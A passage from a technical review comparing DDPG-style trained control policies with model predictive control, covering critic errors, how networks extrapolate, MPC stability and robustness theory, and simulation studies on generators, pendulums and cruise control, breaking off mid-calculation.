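Lillicrap and colleagues checked their critics by comparing estimated returns with the returns in test runs. The estimates were quite accurate for the pendulum and for a pole on a cart, but worse for harder tasks, where the policies often still worked well. They compared returns but not slopes, and used only ordinary runs of each task, so the check provides little evidence about the critic's accuracy in unfamiliar states.

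Errors in the critic can also compound, because its training targets include its own estimates. The actor moves towards actions with high estimates, including those that are high by mistake, and the mistake then enters the targets for earlier states. If the system tries the overrated action, the lower-than-expected reward enters the buffer and corrects the estimate, but this correction does not happen in states the system never visits.

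Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared actors trained with and without a learned critic in *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic*. One method was a variant of DDPG that improves the critic's targets by simulating several steps ahead in a learned model. The other, Hamiltonian Actor-Critic (HAC), has no critic network and instead works backwards through the simulated steps to calculate how each action affects later costs.

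The test used a linear system with five state variables and three actions, in runs of ten steps. Training runs started near (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), with some random noise, and the shifted test runs started at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Both actors performed well from the training start. From the shifted start, the DDPG variant became erratic and diverged, especially in the later steps, while HAC remained stable.

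In this system, the next state equals the present state plus the effect of the action. Without any action, the state would have stayed where it was, so the DDPG variant's own actions must have driven it away. The stable controller was also a trained network without a planner at run time, so using a frozen policy can't by itself explain the failure. Gu and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate value estimates in unfamiliar states. If that is right, the errors must have affected the policy during training, because a DDPG controller doesn't use its critic at run time.

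But the evidence is limited. Gu and colleagues plot only one of the five state variables, averaged over ten random seeds, and report no failure rate. A separate result, obtained under familiar conditions, supports the idea that critic errors reduce performance. On a simulated swimming robot, the DDPG variant scored 37.5 with one critic and 45.9 with five, when it used the lowest of the five estimates to avoid overrating actions, while HAC scored 44.4.

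### What networks do beyond their data

The one-number policy held its output constant beyond 0.5, but a real network might behave differently there, depending partly on its units. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained networks of rectifier (ReLU) units on simple functions. Outside the range of the data, the networks' outputs became linear almost immediately along any line leading away from the origin. A linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in every case.

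Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a straight path away from its training data, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. Xu and colleagues showed that this happens close to the data. They proved it for infinitely wide two-layer networks, in which the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1 over the distance. In experiments, they found the same behaviour in networks of different depths and widths.

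As a result, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued a linear function correctly only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant in training, or when some inputs had always been negative. So if a designer gives a policy a wind measurement as an extra input, but the wind was always zero in training, the data don't determine how the policy will respond to wind.

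Many DDPG actors use ReLU units inside the network and a final *tanh* function that squeezes the output into the motor's allowed range. Far from the data, the input to the *tanh* follows a straight line, which pushes the output to one of its limits unless the line is level. The actor then applies full force in one direction, which is exactly right in the one-number system as long as that direction is inwards.

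For the pendulum, only the speed can take the actor far from its training data, because the actor receives the angle as a cosine and a sine, which always lie between −1 and 1. At a high enough speed, the actor would apply full torque whatever the angle, and the slopes it learned in training would determine whether that torque brakes the rod or drives it faster.

In a network with tanh units in its inner layers, each unit levels off at −1 or 1 for large inputs, so the network's output eventually becomes flat, much like that of the policy that held its output at 0.75. In brief tests by Xu and colleagues, these networks extrapolated a tanh function well if the training data covered a wide enough range, but they did not extrapolate the other functions well.

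Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another pattern in networks with many inputs, such as image and text classifiers. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best single answer a network could give without using its input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, that answer is the average of the training targets. The drift appeared in eight datasets and with three ways of scoring errors, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network.

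Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. Training tunes these layers to respond to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

The straight line and the drift towards a constant probably describe responses to different kinds of unfamiliar input, so the two results may not conflict. Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that keep growing in a fixed direction, which resembles a rod spinning faster than ever before. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs of ordinary size with unusual content, such as rotated digits or sketches of objects, which are more like a robot's camera view of an unfamiliar room. Neither group tested controllers, and DDPG doesn't train its actor on a list of correct answers, so applying the results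 to DDPG involves some guesswork.

For the one-number system, the consequences of each pattern are easy to work out:

| Policy's output beyond 0.5 | States after a start at 1.6 | Starts it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the straight line, clipped at 1 | 1.4, 1.1, 0.65, 0 | all below 2 |
| Stays at 0.75 | 1.65, 1.725, 1.84, 2.01 | below 1.5 |
| Drops to zero | 2.4 | up to 0.5 |

The last row shows an abrupt version of the drift towards a constant, in this case zero, which is the average action if training covered both sides equally. Kang and colleagues suggest designing the training so that the constant is a cautious answer, such as declining to classify an image. This approach could suit a machine that is safe when it stops. But in the one-number system no constant action is safe, because any action that doesn't respond to $x$ lets small deviations grow by half at every step.

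### How small errors grow

Feedback can keep a policy's errors from accumulating. Suppose that the policy's action near zero is always too large by δ. The next state is then δ instead of zero, and so is every state after it. More generally, if the output falls by $k$ for each unit of increase in $x$, a deviation $e$ changes according to

$$e' = (1.5 - k)\,e + \delta$$

It settles at a fixed size if $1.5 - k$ is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if $k$ is less than 0.5. The trained policy has $k = 1.5$ in familiar states and $k = 0$ outside them.

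With the output held at 0.75, a state of exactly 1.5 does not change, but any gap between the state and 1.5 grows by half at each step. The failed run started 0.1 beyond 1.5, and the gap grew to 0.15, 0.225, 0.34 and 0.51. The action was a little too small at first, and it fell further short as the state moved away from those seen in training.

The problem is milder for starts just below the balance point. From 1.4, the policy takes seven steps to reach zero and the planner takes three. After the first step, the policy has reached only 1.35, so a further push of 0.2 would take it past 1.5 and make it fail. The planner would be at 1.1 and could easily recover from the same push. A test that only counts successes after a single push would miss this difference.

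Researchers have studied this kind of growth most closely in *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the states the expert visits. One mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost can therefore grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ rather than $\varepsilon T$.

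DDPG is less exposed to this problem because it trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to. If it brakes slightly late near the top of the pendulum's swing, the resulting transitions go into the buffer, and the actor can learn from them how to recover. This helps only with mistakes that occurred in training, so a new push or a change in the dynamics can still start a chain of errors that the policy never trained on.

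In an early test of changed dynamics, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, then varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3 (*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). DDPG's performance collapsed after even minor changes in length. Two other methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), kept a return of 1,000 over a broad range of lengths. Neither was designed for robustness, and both produced policies that ran without a planner.

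The result counts against DDPG more than against trained policies in general. Even that is uncertain, because Abdullah and colleagues included DDPG only in an appendix and don't show how carefully they tuned it. During training, TRPO and PPO sample actions from a distribution that the policy itself learns, which may have exposed them to a wider range of states. They may also have found policies that respond more strongly to errors. The policy $u = -1.5x$ in the one-number system would stabilise small deviations even if the growth factor changed from 1.5 to anything between 0.5 and 2.5, so a policy can tolerate a wide range of changes even if none occurred during training.

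### Trained networks that look ahead

Some trained policy networks don't only react to the present state but also, to some extent, consider the future as a planner does. The best evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires thinking ahead.

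Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network was *recurrent*, meaning it kept an internal memory and could process the same position several times. It solved more puzzles when it had extra processing time before its first move. The extra time would not have helped a policy that only looked up a reaction to each position.

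Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, then looked for plans inside a network of this type. They trained linear readouts on its activity and could decode where the network would later move and which way it would push each box. When they altered the activity to represent a different route, the network often followed that route. This is stronger evidence of planning than the readouts alone, since a readout can pick up information that the network doesn't use.

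A frozen policy can therefore contain something like a planner, though it isn't clear how often this happens in control tasks. The actor in the original DDPG experiments had two hidden layers and no memory, so it computed each action from the state in one short pass. Such a network can store the results of looking ahead, as the policy $u = -1.5x$ does, but it can't use extra time to revise a plan over repeated passes.

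Internal planning may also help little when the dynamics change. The Sokoban networks learned from their training puzzles how boxes move, and the rules stayed the same in the tests. If boxes began to slide two squares at a time, the networks would presumably keep planning for boxes that slide one, unless they had learned to detect the change.

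## Theory: what replanning guarantees and when it fails

In the one-number system, the planner recovered from a start at 1.6 because it had the correct equation. Control theorists have proved that planners with a correct model reach their target in a wide class of systems, as long as each plan ends in a suitable state. The proof is short, and in most of the ways MPC fails, one of the proof's assumptions doesn't hold.

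### The guarantee with an exact model

With limits on the states and a condition on where each plan ends, MPC's optimisation problem becomes

$$V(x) = \min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, a_i) + \Phi(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \hat f(x_i, a_i), \qquad a_i \in U, \qquad x_i \in X, \qquad x_N \in X_f$$

The sets $U$ and $X$ contain the permitted actions and states. The *terminal set* $X_f$ is a region around the target in which every plan must end. A plan that meets all the conditions is *feasible*, and $V(x)$ is the lowest cost of any feasible plan from state $x$.

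The designer chooses the terminal set and the terminal cost Φ together with a simple feedback rule κ. Inside $X_f$, this rule has to respect all the limits, keep the state in $X_f$, and reduce the terminal cost by at least the cost of each step:

$$\Phi\big(\hat f(x, \kappa(x))\big) \le \Phi(x) - \ell(x, \kappa(x))$$

For the one-number system, let the cost of a step be $x^2$ and take $\kappa(x) = -1.5x$, which brings the state to zero in one step. This rule stays within the force limit of 1 when $|x| \le 2/3$, so that range can serve as the terminal set. With $\Phi = x^2$, the terminal cost falls from $x^2$ to zero, and this decrease equals the cost of the step.

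From 1.6, a planner with a horizon of three steps plans the path

$$1.6 \to 1.4 \to 1.1 \to 0.65$$

at a cost of $1.6^2 + 1.4^2 + 1.1^2 + 0.65^2 = 6.15$. It applies the first action, and because the model is exact, the real state becomes 1.4. The planner now has a new feasible plan without any optimisation. It can keep the remaining two actions and add one from κ, which gives

$$1.4 \to 1.1 \to 0.65 \to 0$$

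at a cost of 3.59. The saving is 2.56, or $1.6^2$, the cost of the step just completed.

The same construction works in general. The old plan ended in $X_f$ and κ keeps the state there, so the shifted plan is feasible too. Its cost is the old cost minus the step just completed, plus the cost of the added step and the change in terminal cost. The condition on Φ ensures that the last two items add up to zero or less. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted one, so

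$$V(x_{\text{next}}) \le V(x) - \ell(x, a_0)$$

$V$ can't fall below zero, so the step costs over a run add up to at most the initial $V(x)$ and must shrink towards zero. If every state away from the target has a positive cost, the system approaches the target. Engineers call $V$ a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a swing with friction.

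The proof compares the new plan only with the shifted one, so the solver doesn't have to find the best plan. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (2016), Allan, Bates and colleagues use this in an algorithm that starts the solver from the shifted plan, called a warm start. The solver may return any feasible plan whose objective value is no higher, or the warm start itself if it finds no improvement. They prove that the system still settles at the target if one extra condition holds near it.

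### Failures with a correct model

Many planners have no terminal set, and Reiter and colleagues note that a terminal cost of zero is widely used. A longer horizon makes the terminal cost matter less but takes more computation. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions* that without these terminal conditions, nothing guarantees that a feasible plan will continue to exist or that the system will be stable.

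A short horizon can make the one-number system unstable even when the model is exact. Suppose the system now has a heavier penalty on effort, with a cost of $x^2 + 3u^2$ per step and a terminal cost of zero. With a horizon of two steps, pushing brings little benefit within the plan, so the planner chooses $u = -0.375x$ and the state grows by 12.5% per step. With a horizon of three steps, the planner pushes almost twice as hard and the state shrinks by 21% per step. A horizon of one step is enough to make the state shrink if the terminal cost equals the true cost of continuing optimally from the end of the plan, which is about $5.31x^2$.

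A short horizon can also leave the planner without a feasible plan. With the terminal set from the first example, a three-step plan exists only for starting states up to about 1.605. If a push moves the state from 1.4 to 1.7, the solver finds no feasible plan, even though full force would bring the state back. A four-step horizon extends the range to 1.74, and longer horizons bring it closer to 2, the limit for any controller.

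A trained policy always produces some action, however poor, but a planner needs a backup for when no plan meets all its limits. The usual remedy is to replace hard limits on the state with penalties, called *soft constraints*. Reiter and colleagues explain that with a suitable, sufficiently large penalty, the planner still stays within the limits whenever it can, and otherwise violates them as little as possible. That doesn't help if even a small violation would be dangerous, in which case Allan and colleagues say a failsafe routine must take over.

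Solvers can also return a bad plan when a good one exists. Most of them improve a plan through small changes and stop when no small change helps. In nonlinear problems the result may be a *local minimum*, which is better than all similar plans but much worse than a very different one. In the lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control*, Rawlings (2025) gives the example of a descending aircraft that should enter a circular holding pattern, which the optimiser never finds.

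Replanning doesn't necessarily free the planner from a local minimum, because the next search usually starts from the last plan (a "warm start"). Sacks (2023) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Novel Strategies for Model Predictive Control by Leveraging Experience*, that this works well when successive problems are similar, but that a large push can make the old plan a misleading starting point. Warm starts are therefore least reliable after large pushes, when replanning is most needed. For example, a robot may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and then be pushed to the right. The solver may keep producing plans that go left, because the plans between the two routes run through the obstacle.

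If the planner has the terminal conditions above, a local minimum makes the route worse but doesn't prevent arrival. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011) even concluded that planners that miss the best plan have the same inherent tolerance of disturbances as planners that find it.

The last problem is time. If the planner in the one-number system needs a full step to compute, its action is based on the previous state:

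$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t - 1.5x_{t-1}$$

The state now oscillates, and the swings grow by about 22% per step. A known delay is easy to correct because the planner can predict where the system will be when the action arrives and plan from there. An occasional overrun is harder to plan for. Allan and colleagues' algorithm handles it by using the warm start, but only if that plan is still feasible.

Less computing time can also make the plan worse. Sacks simulated a rally car whose planner sampled candidate plans at random. The car drove smoothly and fast with 3,840 samples, but slowly and erratically with 64. When the solver's step size was halved, however, the number of samples made little difference.

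### Small disturbances

No real machine lands exactly on the predicted state. Allan and colleagues therefore added an unknown push to every step and an error to every measurement, without telling the planner about either. They proved that for any chosen limit on the initial plan's cost, there is some size of disturbance δ, greater than zero, below which a feasible plan always remains. The state then satisfies

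$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, k) + \gamma(\bar w)$$

where $\bar w$ is the size of the largest disturbance. The first term depends on the starting state and fades over time. The second shrinks to zero with the disturbance. Small pushes therefore leave the system near its target rather than exactly on it.

This proof also relies on the shifted plan. A small push moves the beginning of that plan and therefore its end. Because κ pulls states at the edge of the terminal set inwards, the end has some room to move without leaving the set. The push also raises the plan's cost by an amount σ that shrinks with the disturbance:

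$$V(x_{\text{next}}) \le V(x) - \alpha(|x|) + \sigma(\bar w)$$

Here α is the guaranteed fall in cost, which grows with distance from the target. Far from the target, this fall outweighs the rise in cost, so the system keeps moving inwards.

In the example with the three-step horizon, suppose a push $w$ hits the system as it arrives at 1.4. The deviation grows by half at each of the three steps of the shifted plan, so the plan ends at $3.375w$ instead of zero. It still ends in the terminal set if the push is smaller than about 0.197.

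The theorem guarantees that δ exists, but not that it is large. Allan and colleagues note that δ may shrink when the guarantee covers more starting states. They assume that the model and the cost function are continuous and that all limits on the state are soft. Rawlings points out that every control system fails if the disturbance is large enough.

A slightly wrong model has much the same effect as a push, since in both cases the real state differs from the predicted one. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves robustness bounds for quadratic costs that hold for every horizon length. Model errors accumulate over longer plans, but the stability of the controlled system counteracts this accumulation.

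### When arbitrarily small disturbances are enough

Some controllers work perfectly in theory but tolerate no disturbance at all. Consider a system with two state variables, $p$ and $q$, whose controller produces this behaviour:

$$(p, q) \to \begin{cases} (0, \sqrt{p^2+q^2}) & \text{if } p \ne 0 \\ (0, 0) & \text{if } p = 0 \end{cases}$$

From (1, 0) the system goes to (0, 1) and then to the target at (0, 0). But if a disturbance adds a billionth to $p$ at every step, $p$ is never zero and the system stays at least 1 away from the target.

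*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) showed that MPC can produce controllers with this weakness. An earlier conference paper from the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), describes when it can happen. The system must be nonlinear or have nonconvex constraints, and the problem must include limits on the state, or a terminal constraint with a short horizon. Arbitrarily small disturbances can then hold the system far from its target while every plan remains feasible. This happens only if the optimal cost and the control law are discontinuous at some point, so that two almost identical states lead to very different actions.

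Avoiding an obstacle creates a jump of this kind. When a robot is straight in front of a pillar, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, so a tiny measurement error can decide which way it goes. If the errors keep changing the decision, the robot makes no progress to either side. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that the amount of noise the controller can tolerate necessarily approaches zero as the time between measurements shrinks. A robot that moves sideways at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres between plans if it replans every tenth of a second, but only 1 centimetre if it replans every hundredth. A much smaller measurement error can then make it appear to be back on the other side of the dividing line. Faster replanning can therefore make a controller less robust unless it has some commitment to its earlier choice.

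A jump in the optimal cost doesn't always make a controller sensitive to small disturbances. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, studied a system in which an action $u$ adds $u$ to one state variable and $u^3$ to the other. With three steps to reach zero, the lowest-cost plan for states on the curve $x_2 = x_1^3/9$ consists of three equal actions. Just to one side of the curve, no similar plan reaches zero, and the cost jumps. But after a single action, the system is in a region that the curve doesn't enter. The gap between this region and the curve narrows only near the target, where the jump is small. Allan and Rawlings proved that this controller tolerates small disturbances.

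Designers can often avoid this fault. Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes how to rewrite some problems with state limits so that stability becomes robust, and Allan and colleagues soften the limits for the same purpose. The counterexamples are a reason to simulate a nonlinear planner with noise, because a noise-free simulation can't reveal the fault.

### Planning for disturbances in advance

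A designer who knows how large the disturbances can be doesn't have to rely on an unknown δ. *Tube MPC* plans a path for an imaginary system without disturbances and uses a simple feedback rule to keep the real system close to that path. The real system's possible paths form a tube around the planned one (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, *Model Predictive Control*, 2017). The planner uses tighter limits for the planned path so that the whole tube satisfies the original limits.

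Let unpredictable pushes of up to 0.1 hit the one-number system at every step. Call the imaginary state $z$ and its planned action $v$. The controller applies

$$u = v - 1.5(x - z)$$

The gap $x - z$ then equals the latest push after every step, so it never exceeds 0.1. Correcting the gap can take up to 0.15 of the available force, which leaves 0.85 for the plan, enough to recover any $z$ below 1.7. Since the real state may start 0.1 further out than $z$, the guarantee covers all starts below 1.8. At 1.8, full force against the worst push only holds the state where it is, so no controller could guarantee recovery from there or beyond.

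The guarantee holds only if pushes stay within the assumed bound, so a push of 0.2 would void it. A more cautious designer might assume pushes of up to 0.5, but the guarantee would then cover only starts below 1, even if the real pushes never exceed 0.1. If pushes could exceed 2/3, no controller could guarantee that the state stays within any limit. Allan and colleagues remark that engineers often use conservative estimates because such guarantees usually hold only within the assumed bounds.

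*Min-max MPC* instead chooses the plan whose worst-case cost is lowest. According to earlier work that Allan and colleagues cite, it requires a lot of computation and often performs poorly. *Scenario MPC* considers several versions of the model at once, for example with different masses. The plans for all versions must share the first action and respect the limits, but they may differ afterwards. Lawrence and colleagues prefer this method because it is generally less conservative than min-max MPC and doesn't need the extra feedback rule of tube MPC. If the version could change at every step, three versions and ten steps would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths, so their scheme keeps each version fixed after the first step. The method's guarantees cover only the versions that the designer included.

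A controller can also estimate a disturbance while it runs, as in the earlier example of a steady wind on the pendulum. If a constant push of 0.1 acts on the one-number system, an ordinary planner leaves the state at 0.1 after every step. Once a *disturbance estimator* has added the push to the model, the next plan brings the state to zero.

Engineers call this *offset-free MPC*. They don't need to know the size of the push in advance, provided that the actuator can counter it, but they do need to know its form. An estimator designed for a constant push will lag behind a push that changes quickly. A tube can handle fast changes within its bound. The two methods can work together, with the estimator removing the steady part of the push and the tube allowing for the rest.

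### How an optimiser exploits a learned model

Most of these guarantees treat model error as external to the planner. With a learned model, the planner can make the error worse because it compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, which favours plans whose cost the model underestimates.

If 512 candidate plans, the number that TD-MPC2 draws at a time, are all equally good, and the model's errors in predicting their costs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will look about three standard deviations better than it is. A larger search increases this bias. Real errors also tend to be greatest where data are scarce, so the search favors plans that the data cover poorly.

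Sacks connects this problem to model training, which usually rewards a good fit to recorded data rather than good control. A model can therefore predict ordinary motion well and still be badly wrong about an unusual action. If a pendulum model wrongly predicts that one rare combination of speed and torque carries the rod straight to the top, the planner will search for that combination.

Replanning limits the damage from a model error to one action at a time, but the next plan may rely on the same error, so the rod can stall repeatedly in the same place. A planner with a learned model exploits the model's errors at run time, when its actions have real consequences, whereas DDPG's actor exploits its critic's errors in a similar way during training.

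One remedy is to record what happened and retrain the model on it. Another is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree, since their predictions usually differ most where data are scarce. The penalty also discourages good but unfamiliar plans, and it doesn't account for errors that all the models share.

### An actuator that has lost most of its strength

A wrong model can defeat a planner even without learned networks or a difficult search. Suppose that the actuator in the one-number system delivers only 0.3 of each command:

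$$x' = 1.5x + 0.3u$$

The real force can no longer exceed 0.3, so the limit for recoverable starts falls from 2 to 0.6. A planner that still assumes full strength chooses $u = -1.5x$ and expects to reach zero in one step. Instead, the next state is

$$x' = 1.5x - 0.45x = 1.05x$$

The state goes from 0.1 to 0.105, then 0.110, and after 37 steps it passes 0.6 and is beyond recovery. The planner has an accurate measurement and makes a new plan at every step, but each plan uses the same wrong strength.

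The planner tolerates a large error before this happens. If the actuator delivers a fraction $b$ of each command, the state is multiplied by $1.5(1-b)$ at every step and shrinks if $b$ is above one third. At $b = 0.5$, it still shrinks by 25% per step. A planner that penalises effort tolerates less actuator weakness because it commands smaller inputs. With a long horizon and a very heavy penalty, it would choose about $u = -0.83x$ and fail if $b$ dropped below 0.6.

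A policy trained across strengths from 0.3 to 1 can learn $u = -2x$, which multiplies the state by 0.9 at the lowest strength and by −0.5 at the highest. It is stable throughout that range without estimating the actual strength. With the output clipped at 1, it also recovers every recoverable start at strength 0.3. At full strength, it is slower than a planner with the right model, which reaches zero in one step, because the policy overshoots zero by half the starting distance. Below a strength of 0.25, which is outside its training range, the policy fails too.

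A planner can prepare for the same range. A scenario planner that minimises the squared distance one step ahead, averaged over one model at strength 0.3 and one at full strength, chooses about $u = -1.79x$. This control law is also stable at every strength in between, although at 0.3 the state shrinks by less than 4% per step. The policy and this planner both succeed because their designers foresaw that the strength might vary.

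Tube MPC is less suitable here. If it treats the missing force as an arbitrary disturbance, that disturbance can be as large as 0.7, and no guarantee is possible above 2/3. The real problem is easier because the missing force is always proportional to the command, but a simple bound on its size doesn't include this fact.

The disturbance estimator from the last example doesn't work either. Let $d$ be its estimate of a constant push, which it corrects by a fraction $g$ of each prediction error. The planner now chooses $u = -1.5x - d$, and the result is

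$$x' = 1.05x - 0.3d, \qquad d' = d + g\,x'$$

The determinant of this pair of equations is 1.05 for every value of $g$. A determinant above 1 means some deviations must grow, so no choice of $g$ stabilises the system. With $g = 1$, the state oscillates, and the swings grow by about 2.5% per step. The estimator keeps updating the model, but it does so by adding a push, although the error is in the strength.

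An estimator for the strength solves the problem almost immediately. After the first step from 0.1, it can compute

$$b = \frac{x' - 1.5x}{u} = \frac{0.105 - 0.15}{-0.15} = 0.3$$

The planner puts this value into its model and commands −0.525, and the state reaches zero on the second step. Replanning corrects for the system's current state, but an error in the model remains unless something updates the part that is wrong.

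Measurement noise makes this harder. An error of 0.01 in measuring the next state changes the estimated strength by 0.07 for a command of size 0.15, but by 0.67 for a command of size 0.015. A controller that keeps the state close to zero gives only small commands, so its data contain little information about the actuator. A fault can then go undetected until a large push requires nearly full force.

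## Simulations that compare trained policies with predictive control

In a simulation, researchers know exactly how the planner's model differs from the system it controls, because they supply both. Several groups have used simulations to compare trained policies with planners on the same task. Their results disagree, and only some of them trained their policies with DDPG, so the details of each set-up matter.

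### A generator with known equations

An early comparison comes from power engineering. Ernst, Glavic and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Versus Model Predictive Control*, simulated a generator that feeds a very large grid through a transmission line. After a disturbance, the generator's output swings back and forth, and without control the swings never die out. The controller can damp them by adjusting the line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current. The equation resembles that of a pendulum:

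$$M\ddot\delta = P_m - \frac{EV}{u + X}\,\sin\delta$$

Here δ is the generator's angle, $M$ its inertia and $P_m$ the mechanical power that drives it. $E$ and $V$ are the voltages at the two ends of the line, $X$ is the system's fixed reactance, and $u$ is the reactance that the controller sets every 0.05 seconds.

The learner was *fitted Q iteration*, which estimates the same quantity as DDPG's critic but stores it in 50 decision trees instead of a neural network. It chooses among 11 settings of $u$. Ernst and colleagues trained it on 100,000 single steps, each from a random state with a random action. These steps covered the whole region in which the generator can operate stably, so no test state was out-of-distribution. The MPC planner used the true equations but solved them in coarser time steps than the simulator did.

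The two controllers arrived at very similar policies. MPC's cost was slightly lower with horizons of 5, 20 and 100 steps. MPC damped the swings completely, while the learned policy left small ones, mainly because it had only 11 settings to choose from. The learner's costs rose when it had 1,000 transitions instead of 100,000.

The planner's weakness was its solver, which sometimes failed to converge. Ernst and colleagues computed an action for 1,304 states. There were no failures with horizons of 5 steps or fewer. With 20 steps, one solver failed in 154 states and a better one in 49. With 100 steps, the failures fell to 111 and 26. In 20 states, the coarse time steps meant that the planner's model wrongly predicted that the uncontrolled generator would leave the stable region, which may explain some of the failures. Many of the failed searches had met most of the strict stopping criteria,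 so the planner could often have used their results anyway.

Ernst and colleagues deliberately left disturbances and model errors out of this experiment, so their near-tie is a baseline for performance when nothing unforeseen happens and doesn't measure robustness.

### Friction that the model leaves out

In *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017) varied the size of a model error for a pendulum on a cart. The controller pushes the cart sideways with up to 150 newtons and has 5 seconds to swing the pendulum up and return the cart to its starting point, without moving it more than 2.4 metres to either side. The error is friction in the pendulum's joint, with a coefficient µ that ranged from 0 to 0.2. The learner trained without friction, and the planner's model assumed none.

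The learner had an actor and a critic, like DDPG, but stored both in overlapping grids of cells instead of neural networks. It trained for 200,000 episodes. Of the two planners, the idealised one looked 5 seconds ahead and delivered its answer instantly, while the realistic one looked 3 seconds ahead and computed each action in less than 5 milliseconds. Koryakovskiy and colleagues scored every controller by its *regret*, which is its cost minus the lowest cost any controller could achieve with the true friction.

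Without friction, the frozen learned policy and the idealised planner moved the cart and pendulum in nearly the same way. As friction increased, the regret of both grew. The planner had lower regret until µ = 0.09, after which the policy did. However, the policy started to break the limits on the cart's position at µ = 0.12, while the idealised planner kept within them until 0.18 and the realistic one until 0.19. The policy therefore had lower regret while staying within the limits only between about µ = 0.09 and 0.12. The planner is preferable if keeping the cart on its track matters more than reducing regret.

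Koryakovskiy and colleagues then allowed the controllers to adapt. They added a friction term with an unknown value to the planner's model and used *moving horizon estimation* to find the value that best fits the latest measurements. Engineers call an error *parametric* if the model has a term for it but the wrong number, and *structural* if the model has no such term, so the same friction can be either, depending on what the designer put into the model.

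With the estimator, the planners' regret stayed almost constant over the whole range of friction. The learner instead received 5% more training on the system with friction. It then did better than the realistic planner up to µ = 0.07 and worse beyond that, and its regret was about ten times that of the idealised planner. The extra training took 10,000 episodes (5% of 200,000), or up to 14 hours of motion, while the estimator worked during the 5-second run itself.

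When there was little or no friction, the planner did slightly worse with the estimator than without it, because the estimator's initial guess was wrong and the swing-up is sensitive to early errors.

The study's best-known result is a break-even point at µ = 0.04, beyond which learning beats planning with an inaccurate model. Friction at that level changes the energy used by about 6%. But the break-even point comes from comparing a learner that had extra training on the real friction with a planner that received no information about it. The result shows that data from the changed system are valuable, and they would also have been valuable to the planner. In addition, every run started with the pendulum hanging still and had only one kind of error, so the thresholds apply only to this task.

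### Cruise control with an exact model

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran the most detailed comparison that uses DDPG itself. Their controller keeps a car one second behind the car in front. The state has three parts: the gap error $e$, which is positive when the car is too far back, the speed difference $e_v$, and the car's acceleration $a$. The model is

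$$\dot e = e_v - a, \qquad \dot e_v = -a, \qquad \dot a = \frac{u - a}{0.1}$$

where $u$ is the commanded acceleration, between −3 and 2 m/s². The acceleration appears in the first equation because a faster car needs a longer gap. The model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed.

DDPG trained on these equations and MPC planned with them. Both used the same cost, which for each tenth of a second is very nearly

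$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|e|}{15} + \frac{|u|}{3} + \frac{|j|}{50}\right)$$

where $j$ is the *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The only difference was that DDPG discounted future costs by 1% per step. Lin and colleagues trained DDPG three times, for a million steps each, and kept the best policy. As a benchmark, they also optimised each entire run in one go.

The first test used 75 starting states within the training range, with gap errors of up to 5 metres either way. DDPG's average cost was 5.8% above the benchmark. MPC with a 5-second horizon matched the benchmark to within 0.1%.

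The horizon turned out to be critical. Lin and colleagues varied it for a start in which the car is 5 metres too far back and the car in front is 5 m/s faster:

| Controller | Cost above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 2.6% |
| MPC, 2.5 seconds | 1,413% |
| MPC, 2.7 seconds | 1,370% |
| MPC, 2.8 seconds | 2.2% |
| MPC, 3 seconds | 1.4% |
| MPC, 5 seconds | −0.02% |

A tenth of a second therefore separates a nearly perfect planner from a useless one. Lin and colleagues suspect that the cost function is responsible, since it uses absolute values instead of squares, and a short calculation supports this. Suppose the car accelerates by 1 m/s² for one step. The effort costs 1/9. The car is then 0.1 m/s faster, which reduces the gap error by 0.1 metres at once and by another 0.1 metres every second. Added up over a horizon of $H$ seconds, the saving is

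$$\frac{H + H^2/2}{45}$$

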